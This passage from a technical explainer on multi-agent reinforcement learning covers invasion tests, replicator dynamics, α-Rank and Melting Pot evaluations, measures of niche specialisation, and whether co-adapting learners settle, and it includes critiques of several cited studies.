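5. Let the residents learn again, then let both types learn, and repeat the measurements.

Steps 1 to 4 show what would happen if agents could only choose between the two existing policies. Step 5 tests whether that result still holds after further learning.

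### A worked example

Suppose agents meet at random in pairs and earn these average returns.

| Return to | Against a resident | Against an entrant |
|---|---|---|
| A resident | 3 | 2 |
| An entrant | 4 | 1 |

If x is the entrants' share of a large population, an entrant earns 4(1 − x) + x = 4 − 3x on average, and a resident earns 3(1 − x) + 2x = 3 − x. The first few entrants earn 4 while the residents earn 3, so they should spread. Their advantage shrinks as they meet one another more often, and it disappears at x = 0.5. A rare resident earns 2 while the entrants around it earn 1, so residents can spread too. The two types coexist because each earns more than the other when it is rare.

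Replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory, turns these returns into a forecast of shares. Each type grows in proportion to its present share and to how far its return exceeds the population's average. With two types, this gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(4 − 3x) − (3 − x)] = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

The right-hand side is positive below x = 0.5 and negative above it, so any mixed population moves towards an even split. (The earlier model of farming and foraging had the same form.) At the even split everyone earns 2.5, whereas the residents earned 3 before the entrants arrived. An entrant can therefore spread and leave everyone, including itself, worse off.

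If the entrants' return against each other rises from 1 to 3, entrants earn 4 − x and residents still earn 3 − x. Entrants always earn 1 more, so they take over completely. A rare resident would then earn 2 among entrants earning 3, so residents could not invade in turn. The population's average return stays at 3 throughout.

A test with only a few entrants would miss a type that can spread only when many arrive together. Suppose entrants earn 2 against residents but 4 against each other, while the residents' returns stay the same. Entrants then earn 2 + 2x, which is less than the residents' 3 − x until entrants make up a third of the population. A smaller group dies out, but a larger one takes over. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Blockchain Relayers* (2026) calls the largest share of entrants that residents can repel the invasion barrier, which is one third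 here.

| Do rare entrants earn more than residents? | Do rare residents earn more than entrants? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They coexist |
| Yes | No | Entrants take over |
| No | Yes | Entrants die out |
| No | No | The outcome depends on the starting shares |

These four forecasts cover every case when agents meet in pairs, because the difference between the two returns is then linear in x. In groups of n agents, this difference can be a curve that crosses zero up to n − 1 times. Two types that can each invade when rare might therefore have more than one stable mixture, so the test includes intermediate shares.

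### Why a model of reproduction can describe learning

Replicator dynamics describes reproducing populations, but Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, note that several reinforcement learning algorithms also approach a version of it in the limit. The share x can then stand for the probability that a learner chooses a behaviour. This result doesn't predict how many training steps a change will take, and it doesn't automatically extend to large neural networks.

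In such models, when self-interested agents contest a resource, the population settles at a ratio V/C, where V is the value of the resource and C is the cost of a fight. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a designer who wants a different ratio has to change the environment, because changing the algorithm won't help.

That is too strong for agents that never stop exploring. The same paper also treats Q-learning agents with a Boltzmann policy, which choose better actions more often but keep trying the others, to a degree set by a temperature τ. With two behaviours, such agents come to rest where

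x / (1 − x) = exp((entrant's return − resident's return) / τ)

In the takeover example the difference is always 1. With τ = 0.5, the entrants' behaviour stops at about 88% instead of 100%. An experimenter could mistake the remaining 12% for a surviving niche, but it is only exploration.

### Building a payoff table from trained policies

To get a table of returns for trained policies, the experimenter has to play them against each other. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the analyst chooses a set of policies, simulates the combinations, averages the returns, and looks for equilibria in the table, usually adding policies and repeating the process. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) survey more than 20 years of this work in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*.

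If agents with the same policy are interchangeable, only the number of agents using each policy matters. With n agents and S policies, there are (n + S − 1)! / (n!(S − 1)!) combinations. Three agents and three policies give 10 combinations, while 12 agents and five policies give 1,820.

Wellman and colleagues work through an example with three bidders in a series of three auctions. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. Every policy bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to the goods the bidder has already won. These are the average returns for the two lower fractions, from 10,000 simulations of each combination.

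| Bidders at 0.3 | Bidders at 0.5 | Return to each at 0.3 | Return to each at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 36.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 51.5 | – |

An invasion test has to compare payoffs in a way that matches how the agents change their behaviour. Suppose the residents bid 0.5 and one of them switches to 0.3. Its earnings rise slightly, from 36.8 to 36.9, but the two bidders beside it earn 40.9 each. Agents that copy whoever earns more in their group would therefore drop the low bid. Agents that learn from their own rewards could instead all end up bidding low, because each one earns more after switching. The second bidder to switch goes from 40.9 to 44.7, and the third from 44.2 to 51.5.

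The gain from the first switch is also the least certain. It is estimated at 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.4 if returns vary between auctions with a standard deviation of 30 (an invented figure). The low bid might therefore be at a slight disadvantage until more bidders switch to it.

When all three bidders bid 0.3, none gains by switching to another policy in the table. With five low bidders, each earns 37.6, but one that raises its bid to 0.5 earns 39.2. The extra competitors make the higher bid worthwhile, much as crowding made the second food patch worthwhile. Simulating groups of three would not have revealed this, so the simulated groups should be as large as the real ones.

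That isn't always practical. Analysts sometimes approximate a large game with a smaller one in which each player treats itself as a single agent and every other player as a group of agents. This preserves the effect of one agent changing its policy, which an invasion test needs. Wellman and colleagues cite a study of financial markets that represented up to 216 agents with games of four or six players and found that the error was small compared with the markets' own variability. In the worst case, though, the approximation can be arbitrarily bad.

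### Ranking many policies with α-Rank

Replicator dynamics becomes hard to follow with more than three or four policies. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed a method for ranking dozens. It imagines a population of m agents that all use one policy, and gives one agent a different policy, as a mutant. If the mutant's return exceeds the residents' by d, its chance of taking over the population is

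ρ = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd))

or 1/m if the returns are equal. The parameter α sets how strongly higher returns are favoured. The method assumes that mutants are so rare that each one has taken over or vanished before the next appears. The population therefore jumps from one policy to another, and a policy's score is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run. Analysts repeat the calculation with larger values of α until the ranking stops changing.

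Wellman and colleagues report the method's scores for 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in its training. The version that had completed 99.4% of training scored highest, at 0.39. A version at 86.4% came fifth, above several that had trained for longer. The method can also handle policies that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which Elo ratings can't represent. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for learning in games, implements the method, and *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies it to games that unfold over many moves.

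α-Rank can be badly misleading about coexistence. For a single population, Omidshafiei and colleagues calculate d only from what the two types earn against each other. In the worked example, an entrant earns 4 against a resident and the resident earns 2, so d = 2. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a single entrant takes over with a probability of 18%, while a single resident among entrants does so with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The entrants' score is above 99.99%. It would be the same whether entrants earned 1 or 3 against each other, although replicator dynamics predicts an even split in one case and a takeover in the other.

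The version of α-Rank with separate populations does better here. One population supplies the first player in each pair and another supplies the second, so the calculation uses all four returns. With the same settings, the two populations spend more than 99% of their time with one playing the resident policy and the other the entrant policy.

The choice of method therefore depends on the question. Equilibrium analysis of the table finds mixtures in which no agent would gain by switching to another listed policy. Replicator dynamics predicts which mixture a population will reach from given starting shares. α-Rank estimates which policies will dominate in the long run if mutants keep arriving one at a time and each either takes over the population or dies out.

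### Melting Pot

DeepMind's Melting Pot is a standard set of tests for how trained agents behave among unfamiliar agents. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) motivate it with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or soon become the majority. Their share could change overnight if a competitor recalls its product.

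Each test scenario combines an environment with a background population of bots. Developers may train their agents in the environment however they like, but not with those bots, and the agents can't retrain during the test. The tested agents outnumber the bots in resident mode and are outnumbered in visitor mode, where they act as entrants. Another mode fills every place with copies of a single policy to test what happens if everyone behaves that way.

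The main score is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the bots, rescaled so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the scenario.

The 2021 results include a clear case of a population that does well alone but can't keep out exploiters. In a version of the stag hunt, where cooperation pays only if others cooperate, agents trained on shared rewards did about as well during training as agents trained on their own rewards. In the tests, some of the shared-reward agents scored much closer to random, because they had only learned to cooperate and bots that defected could exploit them. But in a game where agents must clean a river before berries will grow, only agents trained on shared rewards did significantly better than random.

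Some groups also depended on a fixed division of labour. In a game where agents keep two cycles of chemical reactions running, one algorithm's agents did well together and in most tests. They did badly when every player was a copy of the same agent, because each had learned a role that relied on others doing theirs. An invasion test that reports only the entrants' average would hide this dependence.

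*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios. Off-the-shelf algorithms scored close to random in the cooking, rock-paper-scissors and capture-the-flag games. They scored above random in most others, but with considerable room for improvement. The simplest of the three main algorithms came first on average, after coming last in 2021. Agapiou and colleagues think it improved its rank mainly because they had since added a component that normalises rewards.

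The scale from 0 to 1 is unreliable in some scenarios. In more than a dozen, the original exploiter did no better than the random agent, so ordinary agents' scores there look too high. In one cooking scenario the random agent did best, because it stayed out of the way of competent bots while trained agents interfered with them.

A high score in Melting Pot doesn't mean that an agent would spread, either. In one berry-growing scenario, each colour ripens faster when more of it is planted. The four tested agents prefer red berries, but the 12 bots all plant green, and the tested agents do best by accepting green. The scenario measures how well they adapt to the bots' convention, and it keeps the shares of the two groups fixed. An invasion test would have to vary those shares and compare the two groups' returns. Melting Pot can report the bots' returns as a secondary measure. In the 2021 results,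 bots earned more on average alongside agents trained on shared rewards.

Agapiou and colleagues called Melting Pot "far from a solved problem" and made it open source. Their scores are nearly four years old and came from algorithms they had not tuned carefully, so the scores are weak evidence of how well agents trained in 2026 would do.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies cover parts of an invasion test. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) put language-model agents into evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent's success in one phase determined its share of the population in the next. The models did not learn by reinforcement during play, so only selection changed these shares. In one run, the researchers introduced new agents as mutants, one at a time. The population's composition changed less than in two runs without mutants,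 in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. In a run where that chance was 75%, the cooperative strategies died out in the first few phases.

The researchers interpret this as evidence that a steady trickle of mutants disturbs a population less than long matches do. But the comparison uses only a handful of runs, so chance could explain much of the difference. A stable composition also doesn't show whether a mutant earned more than the agents around it, which an invasion test would measure.

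*Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies reinforcement learners and finds a form of coexistence. Its agents play with their neighbours and can copy the best-performing one. When the researchers added an option to persist, agents that persisted and agents that copied supported one another, and cooperation survived in settings where it had previously disappeared. The learners had the new option from the start, so the experiment did not test invasion. An invasion test would place a few persisting agents among trained copiers, and then a few copiers among trained persisting agents. It would also need to record the agents' positions, because an entrant whose neighbours are mostly other entrants may do badly even when entrants are rare overall.

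An entrant may differ from the residents in how it learns rather than in what it does. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) analyses this case mathematically. Its residents and entrants interpret the same world through different models, and the more successful model gains followers. The residents' model is stable if its followers earn more than the entrants in every possible equilibrium, and fragile if they earn less in every one. Otherwise, the result depends on which equilibrium the population reaches. This is another reason to repeat tests of learning algorithms with independently trained populations.

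### When the forecast fails

Sampling error affects the forecast even if the agents never change. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) shows that if every entry in the table is within ε of its true value, an equilibrium of the table may still leave some agent a gain of up to 2ε in the real game. The forecast of shares can be more sensitive. In the worked example, the entrants' equilibrium share is

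x = a / (a + b)

where a = 4 − 3 is the entrants' lead when they are rare and b = 2 − 1 is the residents' lead when they are rare. If each of the four returns could be wrong by 0.25, a and b could each be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Errors of just over 0.5 could turn coexistence into a takeover by either side. If returns have a standard deviation of 5, it takes about 190 independent games per entry before a 95% interval around a lead of 1 excludes zero. Extra games reduce only this kind of error, not the uncertainty that comes from testing a single training run.

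The table also can't show whether a policy outside it could invade. At the even split in the example, all agents earn 2.5, so a new policy that earns 2.6 against that mixture could invade, even if it would have failed against the original residents. The experimenter should therefore repeat the search for entrants against the forecast mixture. Estimating the missing entries from similar policies is risky. In the auction example, interpolation gave a bidder at 0.4 a return of 47.85 against two bidders at 0.3, while simulation gave 50.48. This error would have more than tripled the 0.4 bidder's apparent disadvantage compared with a third bidder at 0.3.

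Entrants may also keep arriving. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) points out that a population can repel every small invasion and still lose its position after a rare run of mutations. In the earlier example with a barrier of one third, five agents in a population of 12 would have to switch to the entrant policy at about the same time to get past the barrier, whereas eight would have to switch back to restore the residents. If each agent switches by accident with a probability of 1% per round, the switch to the entrant policy is more than a million times as likely as the switch back. Over a long enough period, the entrants would be in control nearly all the time, even though the residents would have passed a standard invasion test.

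Finally, the forecast applies only to frozen policies. If agents keep learning, the same table of returns could precede either extinction or takeover, depending on who learns what first. In the coexistence example, suppose the residents learn to reduce an entrant's return against them from 4 to 2.5 without lowering their own returns. Entrants then earn less than residents at every share and die out. If the entrants instead learn to stop hurting one another, raising their return against each other from 1 to 3, they take over.

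An experimenter can detect this by freezing one copy of the population while another keeps learning, and by replaying the table's entries at regular intervals. The forecast needs replacing when a or b changes sign. The KataGo experiments suggest continuing the test for some time after that, because defenders that usually beat every earlier attacker still lost to new ones.

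## Measuring how a population has divided its niches

If an invasion test predicts that several types will coexist, the experimenter still has to find out how they share the available opportunities. The same is true when a population divides itself during training, without any entrants. The answer depends heavily on what the experimenter records.

### What to record

| Record | Division it can reveal | How it can mislead |
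|---|---|---|
| Conditions visited, such as places or seasons | Agents keep to different parts of a map | Agents in the same place may use different food |
| Resources used | Agents eat different food | Agents may take the same food at different times |
| Actions | Agents use different techniques | Two techniques may bring in the same food |
| Each agent's return in each condition | Agents gain by staying where they are | Agents rarely visit some conditions, so the experimenter has to put them there |

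In Allelopathy, for example, both types of shrub grow in the same field, so a map of where the herbivores walk could show no division even if some eat only type A and others only type B.

In *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024) trained 15 agents in three colours, each of which had to move to the landmark of its own colour. On their general measure of policy distance, agents of the same colour were less than 1.1 apart and agents of different colours more than 2.1 apart. When they compared only the agents' tendency to approach their own landmarks, every distance was below 0.01. The population therefore has three behaviours if agents are grouped by which landmark they go to, but only one if they are grouped by whether they go to the matching landmark.

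The result also depends on the period over which behavior is averaged. Suppose three foragers share the two patches from the earlier example. Each day two go to A and one goes to B, and they take turns going to B. On any given day they have divided the patches, but over a month each spends two thirds of its time on A and one third on B. An experimenter who averages over the month would therefore find three identical generalists.

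### The specialization index and mutual information

The specialization index is a score from 0 to 1 for how far one learner concentrates on a single condition. If there are R conditions and the learner spends a share p_c of its effort on condition c, then

SI = 1 − H / ln R, where H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

H is the entropy of the learner's effort across R conditions. It is 0 if all the effort goes to one condition and ln R, its maximum, if the effort is spread evenly. For a learner that divides its effort among four conditions in shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.94 and ln 4 is about 1.39, so the index, 1 − H/ln R, is about 0.32.

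Four such learners have an average index of 0.32 whether they all favour the same condition or each favours a different one. The mutual information between learner and condition distinguishes these cases. It measures how much knowing which learner acted reduces uncertainty about the condition it was in. If all the learners put in the same total effort, it equals the entropy of their pooled effort minus the average of their individual entropies. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

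| Four learners, each with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | Average specialization index | Entropy of pooled effort | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All favour the same condition | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Two favour one condition and two favour another | 0.32 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Each favours a different condition | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.45 |

Of the two measures, only mutual information shows whether the learners have divided the niches among themselves. Mutual information divided by ln R equals the average specialization index minus the index of the pooled effort, so it excludes any preference the learners share. The specialization index is still worth reporting alongside it because it shows how narrow each learner is.

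Biologists use the same idea. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* uses a normalised version to measure how five size classes of a cooperatively breeding fish divide two tasks. *Mutual Information as a General Measure of Structure in Interaction Networks* applies the idea to links between species, such as those between consumers and the resources they eat.

A high mutual information score can hide an uneven division of inputs among agents. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026), which studies self-supervised vision networks rather than reinforcement learners, calls the agent with the lowest error on an input the expert for that input. It then measures the normalised mutual information between the expert and the kind of input. If one kind makes up 97% of the inputs, three others make up 1% each, and every kind has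 its own expert, the score is 1, the maximum, even though one agent handles 97% of the inputs. The paper therefore adds a utilization score, which is the entropy of the expert assignment divided by its maximum. In this example it is about 0.12.

Chance also inflates mutual information. If m learners choose among R conditions at random, an estimate from n independent observations will average about (m − 1)(R − 1)/(2n) nats instead of zero. For four learners, four conditions and 100 observations, that is 0.045 nats, a tenth of the value for a complete division in the table. Visits within an episode usually aren't independent, so the effective n may be much smaller. One check is to shuffle the learners' names within each episode, leave their trajectories intact, and recalculate the mutual information.

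Finally, entropy does not account for how similar the conditions are. A learner that splits its time between 10 °C and 11 °C gets the same index as one that splits it between 10 °C and 40 °C. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) avoids this by defining an agent's specialisation as the inverse of the standard deviation of its skills, and uses a separate measure for the heterogeneity of the whole system.

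### NichePopulation

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, claims that competition alone is enough to make learners specialise. Li tests this with NichePopulation, an algorithm in which eight learners forecast real data. In each round, the environment is in one of several regimes, such as a rising or a falling market. Each learner picks one of five forecasting methods based on its own beliefs about what works in that regime. The learner with the best result wins, and the others learn nothing from the round.

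The winner becomes more confident in its method and raises its affinity α for the current regime r:

α_r ← α_r + 0.1 · (1 − α_r)

The learner then rescales its affinities to sum to 1, and Li calculates the specialization index from them. An optional niche bonus multiplies a learner's reward by 1 + λα_r when its affinity is highest for the current regime.

Li ran 30 trials of 500 rounds on each of six kinds of data: cryptocurrency, commodities, weather, solar radiation, New York taxi traffic and air quality.

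| Population | Average specialization index over the six domains |
|---|---|
| NichePopulation with the bonus (λ = 0.3) | 0.747 |
| NichePopulation without the bonus (λ = 0) | 0.329 |
| Learners that choose methods at random | 0.127 |
| Learners that all use the single best method | 0.002 |

With the bonus, scores ranged from 0.573 for traffic to 0.826 for air quality. Li says that competition causes the learners to divide into niches and that the bonus speeds this up. The score without the bonus is well above the score for random choice, so something else must also concentrate the learners' wins. But every version of NichePopulation let only the winner learn. Showing that competition is responsible would require running the same learners with the losers learning too, and Li leaves softer forms of competition to future work.

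An average index of 0.747 also doesn't show that the learners divided the regimes among themselves, since all eight could favour the same one. Li concedes this for an environment with a single dominant regime, where every learner has a high index and the population has no diversity. The appendix lists the affinities of four learners after 500 rounds. Each learner's highest affinity, between 0.75 and 0.82, is for a different regime, and the mutual information between learner and regime is about 0.62 nats out of a possible 1.39, so these four did divide the regimes. But the example covers only half of one population, and its index values are unreliable. It lists 0.71 for a learner with affinities of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, while Li's worked calculation for the same affinities correctly gives 0.518.

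Li also reports that the specialised populations forecast 26.5% better on average than populations in which every learner used the single best method. This doesn't show that a division of labour was necessary. Each learner keeps separate beliefs for each regime, so one learner could in principle switch to the best method whenever the regime changes. Li acknowledges that the experiments lack comparisons with a forecaster that always switches perfectly and with a group of learners that don't exclude one another.

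#### The comparison with standard methods

Li compared NichePopulation with three standard multi-agent algorithms on four of the six domains. Independent Q-learning (IQL) trains each agent separately, QMIX combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team, and MAPPO is a version of PPO with a shared critic. The three algorithms' average indices were between 0.15 and 0.17, compared with 0.756 for NichePopulation.

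All three were built to earn high reward rather than to specialise, and a population of generalists may earn high reward. They also lack the kind of affinities that NichePopulation updates, so the index can't measure quite the same thing for them. Li used published settings without tuning them for these tasks.

In the comparison, NichePopulation also received its bonus, which directly rewards having a favourite regime. Without the bonus, it scored 0.305 on the weather data, slightly below MAPPO (0.314), QMIX (0.332) and IQL (0.332). QMIX and IQL have identical scores to three decimal places in all four domains. This is very unlikely for two different algorithms and needs an explanation before anyone relies on these baselines.

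### An error in the crowding proof

Li supports the experiments with a theorem, Proposition 1. It states that if there are more learners than regimes and two learners have identical affinities, the population can't be in a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the k_r learners who favour regime r share its value V_r equally, so that each gets V_r / k_r, less a cost of competing. It then gives a learner that moves to a less crowded regime s a payoff of

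V_s / (k_s − 1)

But the newcomer adds one to the number of learners at its destination, so its payoff should be V_s / (k_s + 1). The proof instead treats the move as making the destination less crowded.

This changes the result. Suppose eight learners share four regimes, each worth 1, with two learners on each. Every learner earns 1/2. A learner that moves becomes the third at its destination and earns 1/3, so no learner gains by moving, and the identical pairs are stable. Under the formula in the proof, the learner that moved would earn 1. According to the proof, some regime must also have more than N/R learners, where N is the number of learners, but in this example every regime has exactly N/R.

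Proposition 1 would rule out the outcome it was meant to explain. If each of eight learners specialises fully in one of four regimes, at least two must be identical, so by the proposition no such population could be in equilibrium. But equal sharing makes this a congestion game, and Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has an equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice.

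The appendix doesn't fix the proof. Its extended derivation is for Proposition 2, a lower bound on the specialization index that is zero without a bonus and so gives no information about the effect of competition alone. A later passage repeats the mistake in words. Two specialists in rising markets each get half of that regime's value, while a lone specialist in volatile markets gets the full value of that regime, so Li concludes that the weaker of the pair will move to volatile markets. But that learner would then share the volatile regime with the specialist already there, and would still get half if the two regimes are equally valuable.

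Equal sharing does support a weaker claim, that a completely uniform population is unstable. When regimes are equally valuable, a learner gains by moving only if its present regime has at least two more learners than its destination. If all eight learners crowd into one regime, each earns 1/8, while a lone mover would earn 1. Learners therefore spread out until the numbers in any two regimes differ by at most one. This leaves the pairs in place, whereas competitive exclusion would separate them.

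Even this corrected argument doesn't quite describe the algorithm, in which all eight learners compete in every regime. With no bonus, a learner's affinities only record where it has recently won. They affect neither its choice of method nor its reward, so changing them couldn't make it better off. The evidence for specialisation without a bonus therefore comes from the experiments. The likely mechanism, which Li describes elsewhere in the appendix, is that a learner that happens to win a few early rounds in a regime learns which method works there and keeps winning.

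### Populations that spread across a map

In an earlier and simpler demonstration, *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) trained up to 128 agents at a time on a large game map, where they had to find food and water and could fight one another. Agents received a reward of 1 for every time step they stayed alive. Water never ran out, but an eaten food tile had only a 2.5% chance per step of growing back, so agents competed for food.

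Agents explored more of the map when more of them lived on it at once. Suarez and colleagues then varied the number of populations. Agents in the same population shared a network, and each population had its own network of the same design. A single population tended to follow one deep path into the map, whereas eight populations took many shallower paths in different regions. The follow-up *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) shows the same separation with eight populations and reports that the pattern had saturated by 32 populations.

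Suarez and colleagues' evidence consists of plots of where agents went, with a colour for each population. They didn't calculate an index, and they caution that clear plots depend on an environment where meeting other agents is unfavourable. They obtained the clearest results on one fixed map. On randomly generated maps, populations of every size explored well.

The maps also don't show why the populations separated. Avoiding competition is a plausible reason, but networks that start from different random weights might settle in different regions anyway. Training each population alone on the same map and overlaying the eight results would test this. If competition caused the separation, the mutual information between population and region should be higher when the populations train together than when they train alone.

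It would also help to know how much reward each population gets in another's region. Eight groups that forage in exactly the same way in eight places have divided the space, and each may well get less reward if it moves into a crowded region. But the maps don't support the stronger suggestion by Suarez and colleagues that competition forces a population to discover "a single advantageous skill or trick".

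### Agents evolved for part of a map

*Niching Agents in The Core* (Parker, O'Connor and Asaro, September 2026) is based on moving agents between regions. The agents were evolved to fly and fight in Xpilot, a two-dimensional space-combat game, and don't use reinforcement learning. When one ship shoots down another, the victim returns with a mixture of both ships' control programs, so the programs of successful fighters spread. A ship has to survive for three seconds before it can pass on its program this way.

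The map has four quadrants, each with different obstacles. Parker and colleagues confined 30 agents to each quadrant for 72 hours. They then pitted 16 natives of each quadrant against 16 agents that had evolved on the whole map, and against 16 visitors from another quadrant, in ten 12-hour matches.

Agents confined to one quadrant could reportedly outperform agents trained on the whole map. Part of that advantage may come from practice, because an agent that roams all four quadrants spends only about a quarter of its time in each.

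The matches against visitors are more informative. Agents from the two quadrants with fewer obstacles won both at home and away, so natives of the other two lost at home. If each group had adapted to its own terrain, natives should have won in all four quadrants. The results look more like a difference in general fighting ability than a division into four local specialists. Parker and colleagues suggest that open terrain let agents develop combat skills instead of concentrating on avoiding walls.

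The researchers assigned the quadrants, so even if the natives had won every match, that wouldn't have been evidence that the agents divided the map themselves. All ten matches used the same evolved groups, so they count as a single run.

### Distances between policies

Sometimes the experimenter has no list of conditions or resources to compare. Policy-distance measures avoid the need for one by comparing what agents would do in the same situation. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) collect observations from runs of the task, feed each one to every agent's policy, and compare the resulting probabilities of actions. The distance between agents i and j is

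d(i, j) = average over the observations o of W(π_i(o), π_j(o))

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one probability distribution into the other. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average of d(i, j) over all pairs of agents. It is 0 if all the policies are identical, and it has no upper limit.

Bettini and colleagues trained four agents to move to assigned goals. The agents reached the same reward whether they had four, three, two or one distinct goals among them, so a reward curve alone would not have distinguished these cases. SND fell as more agents shared a goal and approached 0 when all four did.

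They also compared SND with hierarchic social entropy (HSE), an older robotics measure that clusters agents by behaviour. The mutual information in the table follows directly from the assigned goals.

| Team | SND | HSE | Mutual information between agent and goal, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 goals | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0.69 |
| 8 agents, 8 goals | 1.43 | 5.21 | 2.08 |
| 8 agents, 2 goals | 0.81 | 1.91 | 0.69 |

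SND measures how different two agents are on average, so adding agents with new goals barely changes it, while adding agents that duplicate existing roles lowers it. If x is the distance between roles and n agents divide evenly into c equally distant roles, then

SND = x · n(c − 1) / (c(n − 1))

With two roles, SND falls towards x/2 as the team grows, even though the number of roles doesn't change. SND is useful for measuring redundancy, but it doesn't count niches.

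### When different behaviour is not a different niche

Agents can learn different policies even when they have the same role. In the navigation task with three colours, agents of the same colour had the same role and started with the same network weights, but after training their policies were still up to about 1.1 apart. An experimenter should measure this distance between agents in the same role before treating a larger distance as a sign of specialisation.

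SND can also fail to detect a division of roles. It compares policies on identical observations, so agents that share a network score 0 even if they take different roles because they see different things. In one of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, two linked robots had to carry an off-centre load through a gap. A shared network solved it by inferring from its observations which robot it was controlling. Two separate networks reached the same maximum reward with a much higher SND. The separate networks had an advantage only when the researchers added noise to the observations, which reduced the shared network's reward more.

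An average over a whole run can also understate a difference in behavior that matters only briefly. In another task, a large and a small robot joined by a bar had to pass through a large and a small gap. Robots that shared a network never got through, because they couldn't observe their own sizes. Those with separate networks learned to line up with the right gaps, but their SND fell during training because the rest of the journey didn't require them to behave differently.

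An experimenter can test whether a difference in behaviour increases a learner's return by replacing its policy with a copy of another learner's and holding all other policies fixed. The resulting drop in return is the gain G, with the copied policy as the reference policy. In the example of eight learners and four regimes, a learner that copies a member of another pair sees its return fall from 1/2 to 1/3, so its gain is 1/6. If it copies its own partner, its return doesn't change. By this test, the eight learners fill four niches, with two in each.

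The test needs an adjustment for large populations, where one agent switching type hardly affects anyone's return. In the earlier example of coexistence, residents and entrants both earned 2.5 at the even split, so an agent that copied the other type would lose almost no return. The two types still occupied different niches, because each did better when it was rare. An invasion test in both directions would detect this.

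## Judging whether co-adaptation settles and how far it can be predicted

Measures of specialisation describe a population at one stage of its training. If the agents keep learning, their division of the niches may last, disappear and return, or give way to new behaviour. A designer therefore has to judge whether the learning will settle and, if it won't, what they can still predict.

### Four outcomes in the training records

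Learners that adapt to one another may settle on fixed policies, cycle through the same behaviours, or keep producing new ones, as researchers who rely on autocurricula hope. Their policies may also change chaotically, staying within a limited range without ever repeating exactly. Small differences then grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points lead to very different paths even if the learning rule is deterministic.

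The experimenter can tell these outcomes apart by saving copies of the agents at regular intervals and playing the current agents against the old copies. Restarting training twice from the same saved copy, with a tiny change to one restart, also helps.

| Outcome | Behaviour during training | Current agents against old copies | Two nearly identical restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting point | Stops changing, apart from noise | Results level off | Usually end in the same place |
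| Cycle | Returns to earlier forms at fairly regular intervals | Old copies become strong again on schedule | Follow the same sequence, perhaps out of step |
| Continuing novelty | Keeps taking forms absent from the earlier record | Old copies stay beaten, if the new behaviour builds on the old | May find different novelties |
| Chaotic motion | Wanders through a familiar range with no fixed period | Old copies become strong again at irregular times | Separate quickly but cover the same range |

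In deep reinforcement learning, almost any small change soon alters a randomly chosen action, which changes all later experience. Two restarts will therefore tend to drift apart at first even if they are heading for the same resting point, so the experimenter should compare them again much later.

Any of these records can be too short to show whether co-adaptation has settled. In hide-and-seek, about 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and box surfing, which the researchers had not foreseen, and a run stopped in between would have looked finished. A short record can also make learning that will eventually settle look as if it won't. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011), simulated learners sometimes followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point.

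### Why a steady reward proves little

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' rewards always average to zero, so a plot of that average is flat whatever the players do. A plot of one player's reward can also look steady while the players' strategies cycle, because averaging over many episodes smooths out the gains and losses.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews theoretical results in which players' long-run averages behave well while their strategies diverge, repeat or move chaotically. The same happened with people in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, where subjects in fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two games with three moves each. Their average play was close to the equilibrium in every condition, although the data contained strong cycles.

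Average play can also fail to converge for a reason that has little to do with the learners. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez and Sim, 2021) analyses games whose payoffs vary on a fixed schedule, such as by time of day or season, while the equilibrium stays the same. Average play may not converge in even the simplest of these games. Experimenters whose environments have periodic payoffs should check for this before attributing the failure to the agents.

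Recording what the agents do works better, as when Baker and colleagues counted the objects that agents moved and locked. Logging the spread of rewards within short windows also helps, because a cycle that doesn't change the mean reward often changes the spread.

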